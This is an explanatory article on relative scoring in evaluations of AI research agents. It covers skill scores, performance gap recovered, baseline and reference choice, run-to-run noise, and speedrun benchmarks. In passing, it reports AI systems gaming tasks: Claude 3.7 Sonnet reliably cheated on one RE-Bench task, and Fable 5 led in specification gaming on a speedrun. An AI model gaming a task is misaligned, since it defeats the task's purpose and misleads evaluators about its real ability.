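# Scoring a result against a baseline and a reference method: relative scores, run-to-run noise and the detection of small improvements

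## What a relative score measures

A relative score expresses a result's improvement over a baseline as a share of the improvement achieved by a known better method. Evaluators use it when the raw figures would mean little to a reader, and it has become common in tests of whether AI agents can do machine-learning research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique without seeing a recent human one, and reported that it achieved 15% of the human method's gain (35% by a more generous calculation). To interpret the 15%, a reader needs to know which baseline and human result it was measured against, and how much it would change if the whole experiment were run again.

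### The formula

Three measurements go into such a claim. Each is a raw score, meaning a result in its own units: percent of answers correct, loss (a measure of prediction error), training steps, minutes. The baseline is the starting method, the one to beat. The reference method is the better method that evaluators already know, in this case the human one. The candidate is the new method or result whose worth is in question. The reference method's raw score minus the baseline's gives the reference gap, and the relative score, R, is the candidate's own gain over the baseline divided by that gap:

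R = (candidate − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose a baseline scores 60 points on a test, the reference method scores 70 and a candidate scores 62. The reference gap is 10 points and the candidate's gain is 2, so R is 2/10, or 20%. The candidate's raw score equals the baseline plus R times the gap, so a reader can recover the 62 from the 20%, but only with both the baseline and reference scores.

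The same formula works when a lower score is better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes agents competing in the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The baseline needed 3,290 steps, the human record was 2,600, and the best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726. The gain is 2,726 − 3,290 = −564 and the gap is 2,600 − 3,290 = −690. The minus signs cancel, so R is 81.7%. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which works with prediction errors, avoids the negative numbers by putting the baseline first in both differences, which gives the same ratio.

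Multiplying all three raw scores by the same constant does not change the relative score R, because the constant cancels in the division. Adding the same constant to all three does not change R either, because it cancels in the subtractions. R is therefore the same whether the raw scores are accuracies or error rates, minutes or seconds. Taking logarithms of the raw scores can change R, because logarithms stretch one part of a scale more than another.

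A candidate that equals the baseline scores 0, and one that equals the reference method scores 1, or 100%. In the invented case, a candidate at 57 points would score −30% because it is worse than the baseline. A candidate at 73 would score 130%, since the reference method is not the upper limit of the scale. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, is a set of machine-learning research tasks that each come with a strong reference solution, and 24% of the attempts by human experts matched or beat that solution.

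### Noise between runs

The candidate's 62 comes from one run, which is a complete execution of a method from start to final raw score. A second run would probably give a different score, because training a model involves random choices, such as the initial values of the network's weights and the order of the training examples. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. Changing it gives a different run that represents the method equally well.

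The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average. If it is 1.5 points for every method in the invented case, and scores follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of baseline runs land between 58.5 and 61.5, and roughly one in eleven reaches 62 or more without any improvement. Comparing one candidate run with one baseline run is noisier, because both vary. The difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a candidate identical to the baseline would show a gain of 2 points or more about one time in six. On the relative scale, the 1.5 points become 15 percentage points, which is close to the candidate's 20%.

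Averaging over several runs reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard error is the standard deviation of an average. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation of single runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 0.75 points for four runs and 0.5 for nine. Halving it takes four times as many runs. The standard error determines the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. The interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured average. A single candidate run at 62 gives an interval of about 59 to 65, which includes the baseline's score of 60. Nine runs that average 62 give an interval of about 61 to 63, which excludes 60, but the baseline also needs repeated runs before anyone can treat its score as exact.

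A "±" in a table can stand for either the standard deviation or the standard error. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which tested seven coding agents on seven research challenges, gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs for each agent and task, on the grounds that typical performance matters more than an isolated best run. The standard error of each mean is the standard deviation divided by √5 (about 2.2).

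### Where the formula comes from

Weather forecasters needed a relative score in 1884, when Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps announced that 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado predictions had been correct, a success rate above 96%. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of those occasions (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Someone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been correct 2,752 times. With that constant prediction as the baseline and a perfect record as the reference, Finley's R is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or about −86%.

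That score is unfair to Finley, whose forecasts did have some skill. Within the year, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied by asking how many correct forecasts someone would make by issuing the same number of tornado warnings at random. The number is about 2,656. Against this baseline, Finley's forecasts score 36%, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre. His 28 correct tornado warnings were about 15 times the number expected by chance. Both scores are calculated correctly, and only the choice of baseline determines whether he appears skilled or worse than useless.

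M. H. Doolittle described the chance-corrected score in 1888 but dismissed it as having no scientific value. It is now named after Heidke, who published it in 1926. In 1951 Glenn Brier and R. A. Allen defined the general form of a skill score as the actual score minus the chance score, divided by the total number of forecasts minus the chance score. Meteorologists still use a broader version, in which any simple forecast can replace chance. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the meteorological working group JWGFVR, suggests that persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or the long-term average is usually a better choice. Meteorologists call this simple forecast the "reference", but in the terms above it is the baseline. The upper endpoint of their scale is a perfect forecast, so a skill score cannot exceed 1.

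The same expression also arose in the study of human judgement. In 1892 Francis Galton measured how far the fingerprint patterns on a person's two hands agree. Per 100 pairs of ring fingers, 26 had a whorl on both sides. Chance would have produced about 14, and the most his totals allowed was 31, so he scored the likeness at (26 − 14) / (31 − 14), or 71 degrees on a scale of 100. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published what is now called Cohen's kappa, which does this for two raters who sort items into categories. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. If two raters agree on 80% of items where chance alone would yield 50%, kappa is 0.6. Heidke's score is the same calculation, with forecasts and observed weather in place of the two raters' judgements.

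Most video games have no perfect score to use as an upper endpoint. When DeepMind researchers trained a learning program on 49 Atari games in 2015, they set random play at 0 and a professional human games tester at 100%. This put games with very different points systems on one scale, though an average over them can depend heavily on a few games in which the program scores many times higher than the human. The resulting human-normalized score can exceed 100%, because it measures progress towards a person's score and not, like a skill score, towards a perfect one.

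The version most familiar in AI safety research is performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the people. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small, weak model on correct labels and measure its performance. This is the baseline.
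2. Let the weak model label fresh examples, mistakes included, train a large, strong model on those labels, and measure the result. This is the candidate.
3. Train the same strong model on correct labels. Its performance, the "strong ceiling", is the reference.

PGR is then the same as R. With GPT-4 as the strong model and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, plain training on the weak labels typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Those models are now obsolete, but *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same definition of PGR.

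PGR is negative when the strong model does worse than its weak supervisor, as happened for 11 of 19 kinds of artificial image degradation in an image-recognition experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). PGR is misleading when the reference, which is meant to be the ceiling, scores below the baseline. If the baseline scores 60, the reference 58 and the candidate 59, the formula gives (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, so the candidate appears to have recovered half the gap when it actually lost a point. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) rightly treats PGR as invalid in such cases and prints a dash.

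### What rescaling gains and loses

Evaluators accept these complications for two reasons. First, steps, accuracies and losses are in different units and can't be added together, and even two accuracies may not be comparable if one test is much easier than the other. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for forecasters, says that a skill score can be "safely" compared across datasets because it divides by the whole range of possible improvement. Second, relative scores are easier to interpret. Few people can judge how big an improvement 564 fewer training steps is, but most can understand that an agent covered about four-fifths of the distance to the human record.

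A relative score measures performance against humans only if the reference is a human result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searching for better ways to train a strong model under weak supervision. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The reference was a model trained on correct labels, so 0.97 does not mean 97% of what the humans achieved. With the researchers' result as the reference, the agents' score would be 0.97/0.23, or about 420% of the human gain. A later Anthropic study reported the "percentage of safety gap closed", using a theoretical perfect score as the reference. On tests of deception, its agents averaged 85% and six human researchers averaged 20%. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so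 the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

Comparing relative scores across datasets can also mislead, because dividing by the gap removes its size, which a reader may need to know. Twenty percent of a 10-point gap is 2 points, while 20% of a half-point gap is a tenth of a point, which few people would care about. A relative score also hides the level of accuracy. For one of the model pairs in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, a perfect PGR of 1.000 corresponds to 85.5% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but only 7.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) computed PGR, found that its variation from one weak model to another gave no meaningful insight, and went back to plain test accuracy.

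Neither relative nor raw scores measure practical value. Meteorologists distinguish the quality of a forecast from its value to someone making a decision. JWGFVR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that the methods that win its speedrun would scale up or be useful in real model training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the Anthropic experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on small models, to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The improvement was half a point, within the noise, though they tested only that method and suspect that the way they elicited judgements from the larger model was at fault.

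## Choosing and measuring the baseline and the reference

With a baseline that scores 60 and a reference method that scores 70, the candidate's 62 points give a relative score of 20%. If the test is multiple choice with four options, random guessing scores about 25, and an evaluator who uses guessing as the baseline would report (62 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 82%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much of a known improvement the candidate reproduces, and the second measures how much of the reference method's above-chance performance it achieves. The evaluator has to decide which of these to claim before choosing the baseline and reference, and then has to measure both as carefully as the candidate.

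### Which baseline

A random-guessing baseline is easy to define and hard to manipulate, but it makes almost any competent method look close to the reference. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals that had introduced deep-learning methods. They set 0 at the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always picks the most common class, and 1 at the published method's score. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a baseline for each task, which had to run within 30 minutes without pretrained weights or graphics processors. These baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the gap, and on 12 tasks they matched or beat the published method. "Simple" is a loose description, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. Even so, a new method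 that scores 97% on this kind of scale may have contributed very little. If a quickly written model already reaches 95.5%, the new method has covered (97 − 95.5) / (100 − 95.5), or a third, of the remaining distance.

Working but untuned code is a more demanding baseline, though still easy to improve on. RE-Bench, the 2024 set of research tasks, uses this baseline. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, Neev Parikh of the evaluation organisation METR explained that the task designers wanted early improvements to be easy so that weaker agents would not all score zero. As a result, the first tenth of the scale takes much less skill to gain than the last.

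A claim that a new method improves on current practice needs a tuned baseline, meaning the best version of what people already use. OpenRSI's benchmark, previewed in September 2026, scores agents against the human training recipe they start from. *MLS-Bench* (2026) puts weak and strong baselines on one scale, with the worst at 0 and the best at 0.5. The baselines include the strongest established method that its developers could reproduce, so an agent that only recalls a known method is unlikely to score above 0.5.

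The baseline should not depend on who else takes the test. AIRS-Bench, as *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes it, sets 0 at the worst score of any agent. If the worst agent scores 50 and the reference is 70, an agent at 62 gets 60%. When someone enters a new agent that scores 30, the same 62 rises to 80%. (AIRS-Bench also takes logarithms, so its own figures would differ, but they would move in the same direction.)

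### Which reference

The easiest reference to obtain is a published result. *NatureBench* (2026) takes the best score from each task's source paper, but it uses no baseline and divides the difference from the published score by that score. In the invented example, this gives the candidate (62 − 70) / 70, or −11%, and the baseline −14%. These scores show that both fall short of the reference, but not that the candidate has closed a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the reference.

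Each RE-Bench task has a reference solution made for scoring. According to The Cognitive Revolution's interview, the task's designer spent a few days to a week on this solution, after reading up on the best techniques, and its score is defined as 1. Most experts score lower than this in a working day. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives median human scores of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Scores above 1 are possible, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists estimated maximums between 1.25 and 2.53, depending on the task.

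The best human entry in an open contest is often a stronger reference, because many people have tried to beat it. However, its score may be partly due to luck, and entrants can disagree about which record should count, as they do in the nanoGPT speedrun.

Where no good human solution exists, an evaluator can search for a reference solution by computer. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), AI agents run four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. Each agent then recommends settings for temperature, light and carbon dioxide, and its score is the profit margin per square metre under weather it has not seen. The baseline, which Ding and Feng call the "fixed reference", is a standard grower setting that needs no experiments and earns €29.34 on average. The reference is the best policy that a numerical search found on eight of the 48 test sites, and it earns €7.56 more than the standard setting.

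On those eight sites, a conventional optimization program gained €4.83 over the standard setting, so its R is 4.83/7.56, or 64%. The best of three inexpensive language models finished €0.70 below the standard setting, for an R of −9%. Repeating the search on two sites changed the best-known result by €1.63 and €2.05, so better policies probably exist. If the true optimum were €2 higher, the optimization program's R would fall from 64% to 51%. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents on unfamiliar games, shows this kind of uncertainty by labelling its reference scores. An "exact" reference comes from a proof or a solver with full information, a "partial" one is a proven value that may not be the best, and an "estimated" one comes from a search or a cap on the score. Other benchmarks could easily add such labels.

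### Rerunning the endpoints

After choosing two methods, the evaluator must either run them or copy their published scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the other models in a single setup. Copying is sometimes unavoidable because the other model may not be available to run. *Rufus-Air* (2026) handles this well by giving the source of every copied number and warning that the table is "not a comparison under a common setup".

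Published scores for the same method can differ a great deal. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, which makes predictions about networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than in an earlier paper. He calculated what is in effect a relative score for the better published figure, with the paper's own figure for the method at 0 and the best result by any method at 1. This score was at least 0.5 in 38.5% of cases. Some of these differences will be spurious, since Ritzert acknowledges that his pipeline can mix results from incompatible test procedures.

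Rerunning a baseline does not guarantee a fair score either. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models well below the official figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when evaluated correctly. They attribute the shortfall to details such as the prompt format, how the test software extracts answers, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The safest procedure is to rerun both the baseline and the reference, compare the results with the published figures, and explain any large discrepancy before calculating R.

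### Equal tuning, data and hardware

Researchers also need to put equal effort into the baseline, the reference and the candidate. In machine learning, most of that effort goes into tuning, which means trying different values for settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong baseline with AdamW, the standard algorithm for training language models. It recommends comparable tuning budgets for the baseline and the new method, and warns that the new method can also perform worse if it has to use settings chosen for AdamW.

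Unequal tuning has produced many apparent advances, and a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline cannot show which new methods are better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 training algorithms and found that careful tuning of AdamW removed most of the advantages claimed for its rivals. The best remaining speedup shrank to 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. On two of its four datasets, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) found no alternative that beat a well-tuned AdamW. Three alternatives won by tiny margins on the third dataset, and only the fourth showed a substantial improvement.

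Weak baselines and flawed data can inflate the same result. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) tests whether a system that combines several trained models performs better when it uses the models' internal features as well as their predictions. Performance is measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the comparison included stronger systems that used predictions alone, the apparent benefit of the features fell from 0.179 to 0.105 on one collection of models and from 0.232 to 0.060 on another. Weak baselines had therefore inflated the benefit by 0.172 on the second collection, but this inflation fell to 0.096 after duplicate examples were removed from the data.

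A score that involves time depends on the hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that the organisers of AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, recalibrated its time limits when they moved from eight older graphics processors to four newer ones. Compute should match too, so if the candidate trains for longer than the baseline, the baseline should get the same extra time.

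Some signs suggest that a baseline has received too little effort, and SlowLab's history includes several. Ding and Feng's first optimization program earned €7.30 less than the standard grower setting, which requires no experiments, so they replaced it before the main test. In the replacement, the best value for one important setting was the largest of the three they had tried, which suggests that an even larger value might work better. They later discovered that the program had received some inputs in the wrong order. Fixing this raised its average from €31.10 to €33.62, and its lead over the strongest language model grew from €1.43, which was not statistically significant, to €3.99.

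The comparison still favours the optimization program in one respect, because the program starts from the standard grower setting and the language models work without it. Ding and Feng say so, and interpret the result as the gap between general-purpose agents and a specialized program.

### How an error in an endpoint changes R

Calculus shows which endpoint needs more care. Write b for the baseline, r for the reference and c for the candidate, so that R = (c − b) / (r − b). Differentiating with respect to b gives −(r − c) / (r − b)². Since (r − c) / (r − b) is the share of the gap that the candidate has not covered, or 1 − R, this simplifies to:

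dR/db = −(1 − R) / (r − b)

The reference appears only in the denominator, so its derivative is −(c − b) / (r − b)², or:

dR/dr = −R / (r − b)

In the invented example, R is 0.2 and the gap is 10 points, so each point of error in the baseline moves R by about 0.08, and each point of error in the reference moves it by about 0.02. These figures are approximate because they come from derivatives, which are exact only for very small errors. The table gives the exact results for one-point errors, with the candidate at 62 throughout.

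| Error | Baseline | Reference | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 20.0% |
| Baseline 1 point too low | 59 | 70 | 27.3% |
| Baseline 1 point too high | 61 | 70 | 11.1% |
| Reference 1 point too low | 60 | 69 | 22.2% |
| Reference 1 point too high | 60 | 71 | 18.2% |
| Both 1 point too low | 59 | 69 | 30.0% |

The largest distortion occurs when both endpoints are wrong in the same direction. This can easily happen when an evaluator copies both from a paper whose test software scores everything a point lower than the evaluator's own. The error would have cancelled if that software had also scored the candidate, so using one setup for all three measurements matters more than getting any one of them exactly right.

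An error in the baseline matters most when the candidate has barely improved on it, which is also when people argue about whether it has improved at all. At R = 0.5, errors in the baseline and the reference matter equally. At R = 1, an error in the baseline makes no difference, and above 1, a baseline that is too low reduces R instead of raising it. With a baseline of 60 and a reference of 70, for example, a candidate at 73 drops from 130% to 127% if the baseline is measured one point too low. Every error has a larger effect when the gap between the baseline and the reference is small. If the baseline were 60, the reference 61 and the candidate 60.2, R would be 20%, but measuring the baseline one point too low would raise it to 60%. Random errors in the baseline and the reference follow the same rules, except that they can push R either way.

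### A weak starting point: RLDiscover

An experiment by Li, Ge and colleagues (*RLDiscover*, October 2026) shows how much a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. They used a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms, tested the variants, and kept the best. They ran this search on nine tasks in which a simulated body learns to move, starting from two implementations of a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic. One was their own, and the other was an established open-source implementation that they reran with the same network size and settings. Each search could try up to 240 programs, and the final comparison used three seeds per program.

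The average gain was 35.0% when the search started from their own implementation and 9.2% when it started from the open-source one. Each percentage is the increase in a program's return (its total reward on the task) divided by the return of the program that its search started from. The two averages therefore have different baselines, and neither is a relative score in the sense of R.

In the HalfCheetah task, for example, a two-legged simulated animal learns to run. Starting from Li and colleagues' own implementation, the search raised the return from 5,094 to 9,054, a gain of 77.7%. Starting from the open-source program, which already scored 11,002, the search added only 0.6%. With Li and colleagues' implementation as the baseline and the original open-source program as the reference, the first search has an R of 67%, meaning that it closed about two-thirds of the gap to a program that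 anyone could already download.

Across all nine tasks, the improved versions of the weaker implementation average about 2% worse than the open-source starting programs, not 35% better. They beat the open-source starting program on five tasks and lose on four, mostly by wider margins. The larger gains also occur where we would expect them if the baseline were responsible. On the five tasks where the open-source program began well ahead, the average gain was 59% from the weaker start and 5% from the stronger one. On the four tasks where the two programs began within 10% of each other, the search from the open-source program always produced the larger gain, even on the two where it began slightly behind.

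The search still improved the open-source program on all nine tasks, including by 27.3% on the Ant task. However, Li and colleagues report that six of those nine gains are smaller than the combined standard deviation of the runs before and after, and three seeds are too few to settle whether gains of that size are real. They were right to run the second experiment, because readers could not have told from the 35.0% alone how much of it came from the starting point.

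### Correcting for guesses and faulty questions

Sometimes the endpoints are the limits of the test, which are not always 0 and 100. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks into one measure of model capability, Epoch AI rescales results so that guessing scores 0 where guessing earns points, and so that the highest achievable score is 1 where a known share of the questions is faulty. The corrected score is (raw − guessing) / (maximum − guessing), which is R with guessing as the baseline and the achievable maximum as the reference. On a four-option test without faulty questions, a raw score of 62% becomes (62 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 49%.

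The score expected from guessing depends on the measure. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) sets this score at 0 for a success rate and at 50 when a judge picks the better of two answers. For a measure of how well a model predicts text, the paper uses the score of a predictor that treats every option as equally likely.

Correcting for the highest achievable score can change a result substantially. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had faults in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers and 40% in the fourth. If models earn nothing on the faulty questions, the maximum score on the first three tiers is 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. The correction also depends on the estimated fault rate. If the true rate were 35%, the corrected score would be 62%. A repaired test is better than a correction, and Epoch AI uses only the score from the second version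 when a model has taken both.

Neither correction changes the invented candidate's 20%, because all three raw scores shift and stretch together.

Setting the floor of a scale too low can hide a real improvement. In MountainCar, another of the RLDiscover tasks, a car has to climb out of a valley. The worst possible return is −200, which scored 0.908 out of 1. The search turned a program that failed in all ten runs into one that succeeded in eight, yet the score rose only to 0.937. Li and colleagues noticed the problem and based their conclusion on the success rate.

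### Fixed or updated references

A reference goes out of date when someone publishes a better method. Suppose a new method scores 74 on the invented test. If it replaces the old reference, the candidate's R falls from 20% to 2/14, or 14%, although the candidate still scores 62. If the old reference stays, the 20% remains comparable with earlier results but no longer measures progress towards the best known method.

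Many benchmarks keep the reference fixed. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) sets both endpoints when it builds each task, and AIRS-Bench uses the best published result at the time of its own release. A fixed reference makes it easier to compare scores from different dates. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI reports that the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, which would mean little if the reference solutions had changed. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic had also used five, leaving out one task on which an agent could succeed by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. A fixed reference stops being informative once most models pass it. On a pass/fail version of the tasks from Wijk and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 97% of the time.

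An updated reference suits claims about the present, such as how close an agent comes to the best current human method. An update can also be necessary when the hardware changes or the test turns out to contain errors. However, old and new percentages are then no longer comparable unless someone recalculates the old ones.

A fixed reference works better for tracking progress over several years, provided that its date appears beside the score. It is the wrong choice for judging a new method, because a method can reach 100% of a 2024 result and still be well behind current practice. Evaluators can serve both purposes by publishing the raw scores of the baseline, reference and candidate, so that anyone can recalculate R when a better reference appears.

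## Choosing the scale: differences, ratios and logarithms

The same three measurements can give different relative scores, depending on the scale. Suppose training a model takes 100 minutes with the baseline, 50 with the reference method and 75 with the candidate. The candidate saves 25 minutes and the reference saves 50, so R is 50%. In terms of speed, the baseline completes 0.6 training runs an hour, the reference 1.2 and the candidate 0.8, so R is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1.2 − 0.6), or 33%. With the logarithm of time, R is log(100/75) / log(100/50), or about 42%. All three scales put the baseline at 0% and the reference at 100%, and they always rank methods in the same order.

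### Time saved, speed and the logarithm of time

Time saved is a suitable measure when the amount of work is fixed. A team that has to train 12 models needs 20 hours with the baseline, 10 with the reference and 15 with the candidate, so the candidate saves half as much time as the reference. If the team instead has a fixed amount of time, speed is the suitable measure. In 10 hours it can train 6 models with the baseline, 12 with the reference and 8 with the candidate, so the candidate's gain over the baseline is a third of the reference's.

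A logarithmic scale suits improvements that build on one another, because equal percentage cuts count equally. For example, two successive changes that each cut training time by 29% take it from 100 minutes to 71 and then to 50. On the logarithmic scale, each change accounts for half of the gain. If the gain is measured as time saved, the first change accounts for 59% and the second for 41%, although both are equally effective. If it is measured as an increase in speed, these shares are reversed. The logarithm also gives the same R whether the raw score is a time or a speed.

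A candidate between the baseline and the reference always scores highest on time saved and lowest on speed. The order reverses for candidates faster than the reference. One that takes 40 minutes scores 120% on time saved, 132% on the logarithm and 150% on speed. The choice of scale matters less when the reference is only slightly faster than the baseline. In the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, for example, Claude Fable 5's score of 81.7% on steps saved would be 78% on speed.

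### Fraction of speedup recovered

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, measure time saved. Their benchmark uses the main nanoGPT speedrun, which counts minutes of training on eight H100 graphics processors instead of training steps. An agent receives the training script behind one record and tries to match the next. The contest's 21 records give 20 such steps. Zhao and colleagues left out one step whose gain came entirely from a software upgrade, which leaves 19 tasks. They also reran the human records on the hardware that the agents used. The score for each task is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR):

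FSR = (previous record's time − agent's time) / (previous record's time − next record's time)

This is R with the previous record as the baseline and the next record as the reference. The benchmark's overall score is the average over the 19 tasks.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 40% when it received pseudocode for the next record's changes, and 46% at best when it also received a text description and a short mock paper. In a further experiment, o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup and 20% of the second, and by the third its code showed no speedup.

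The choice of scale makes little difference for a typical task. The speedrun record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to just under 3 in May 2025, in 20 steps. If every step had cut the time by the same percentage, about 13%, an FSR of 50% would become 47% on a speed scale. The difference is large over the contest's whole history. With 45 minutes as the baseline and 3 as the reference, a method that takes 10 minutes scores 83% by time saved, 56% by the logarithm of time and 25% by speed.

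The models in that study are now obsolete, but reproducing published results remained difficult for agents in 2026. In one part of *NatureBench*, a set of 90 tasks from Nature-family papers, agents received the source paper and had to reproduce its method. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. *NatureBench* attributes the failures to the limited computing budget and the agents' ability, not to faulty tasks. These counts of successes are not comparable with o3-mini's 46%, because the tasks come from different sciences and the 46% is an average of partial gains.

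Newer speedrun tests ask agents to improve on the best known method. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 took the lead in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one graphics processor. As the title indicates, it also led in specification gaming, meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. METR (2026) tests new models on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong performance on this task was one of the main reasons METR judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at work whose results are easy to verify.

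### Dividing by the published result

As a formula, NatureBench's own baseline-free score for a raw score m and a published result p is:

g = ± (m − p) / |p|

The sign is positive when higher raw scores are better and negative when lower ones are, so g is 0 when the agent matches the paper and positive when it does better. This avoids the need to find and run a baseline, but g then measures something different from R. When higher is better and p is also the reference, the two are related by:

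g = −(1 − R) × (reference − baseline) / reference

The first factor is the share of the gap that remains, and the second is the size of the gap relative to the published result. On an easy task, where even the baseline scores nearly as well as the paper, the second factor is small, so every competent agent gets a g close to 0. The two invented tasks below show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Task | Baseline | Published result | Agent | R | g |
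|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 95 | 91 | 20% | −4.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 40 | 34 | 80% | −15.0% |

The agent's R was much higher on the hard task, where it covered four-fifths of the gap, but its g was higher on the easy task. Submitting the baseline itself on the easy task would give a g of −5.3%, which is still higher than the agent's −15% on the hard task.

Unlike R, g also depends on whether results are expressed as accuracies or error rates. Suppose the paper reports 99.9% accuracy and the agent reaches 98%. Then g is −1.9% when calculated from the accuracies, but −1,900% when calculated from the error rates of 0.1% and 2%. With a baseline of 90% accuracy, R is 81% either way.

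Dividing by very small numbers produces some odd averages in NatureBench. Claude Opus 4.7 has a median g of −0.007, or 0.7% below the published result. Its mean is −4.54, or 454% below, because a few tasks have very large negative scores. NatureBench's developers checked the extreme cases and found no faulty tasks. They rank agents by how often they at least match the published result (g of at least 0) or clearly beat it (g above 0.1). Opus 4.7 at least matches it on 47.8% of tasks and clearly beats it on 17.8%.

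Counting successes removes the influence of extreme values, but whether an agent passes the 0.1 threshold still depends on how the paper reports its result. If the published accuracy is 95%, an agent would need an impossible accuracy of more than 104.5% to pass. If the paper instead reports the equivalent 5% error, an agent that reduces it to 4.4% passes with a g of 0.12. On some of the tasks where no agent clearly surpasses the published result, the formula may therefore make doing so impossible.

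Dividing by the published result works best for quantities with a natural zero and plenty of room for improvement, such as running time or cost. For most accuracy measures, R is more informative if a fair baseline is available.

### Scores close to perfect

On a plain accuracy scale, an improvement from 90% to 99% is ten times as large as one from 99% to 99.9%. Both cut the error rate to a tenth of what it was. AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks, gives them equal weight by converting every raw score before it calculates R. *AI Research Preference Models* gives the conversion as:

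φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

Here s is the raw score and s_opt is the perfect score. For accuracy, s_opt is 1 (100%), so an accuracy of 90% converts to a score of 1, 99% to 2 and 99.9% to 3. With a baseline of 90% and a reference of 99.9%, a candidate at 99% has an R of 91% on plain accuracy and 50% after the conversion.

The conversion makes sense when mistakes interrupt a long process. A system that makes an error on 10% of its steps fails about once every 10 steps, and cutting the rate to 1% and then to 0.1% extends the interval to 100 and then 1,000 steps. Plain accuracy is better when every mistake does the same harm. Over 1,000 independent questions, the first improvement prevents 90 mistakes and the second only 9.

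The conversion has a milder effect when scores are far from perfect. In the invented example with scores of 60, 62 and 70 out of 100, it lowers the candidate's R from 20% to 18%. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a research agent, gives task-by-task results on AIRS-Bench. On a task that involves finding relevant code, the published result is 0.611 and the best competing agent reached 0.449. That agent's normalized score is 63%, and it would be 73% without the logarithm.

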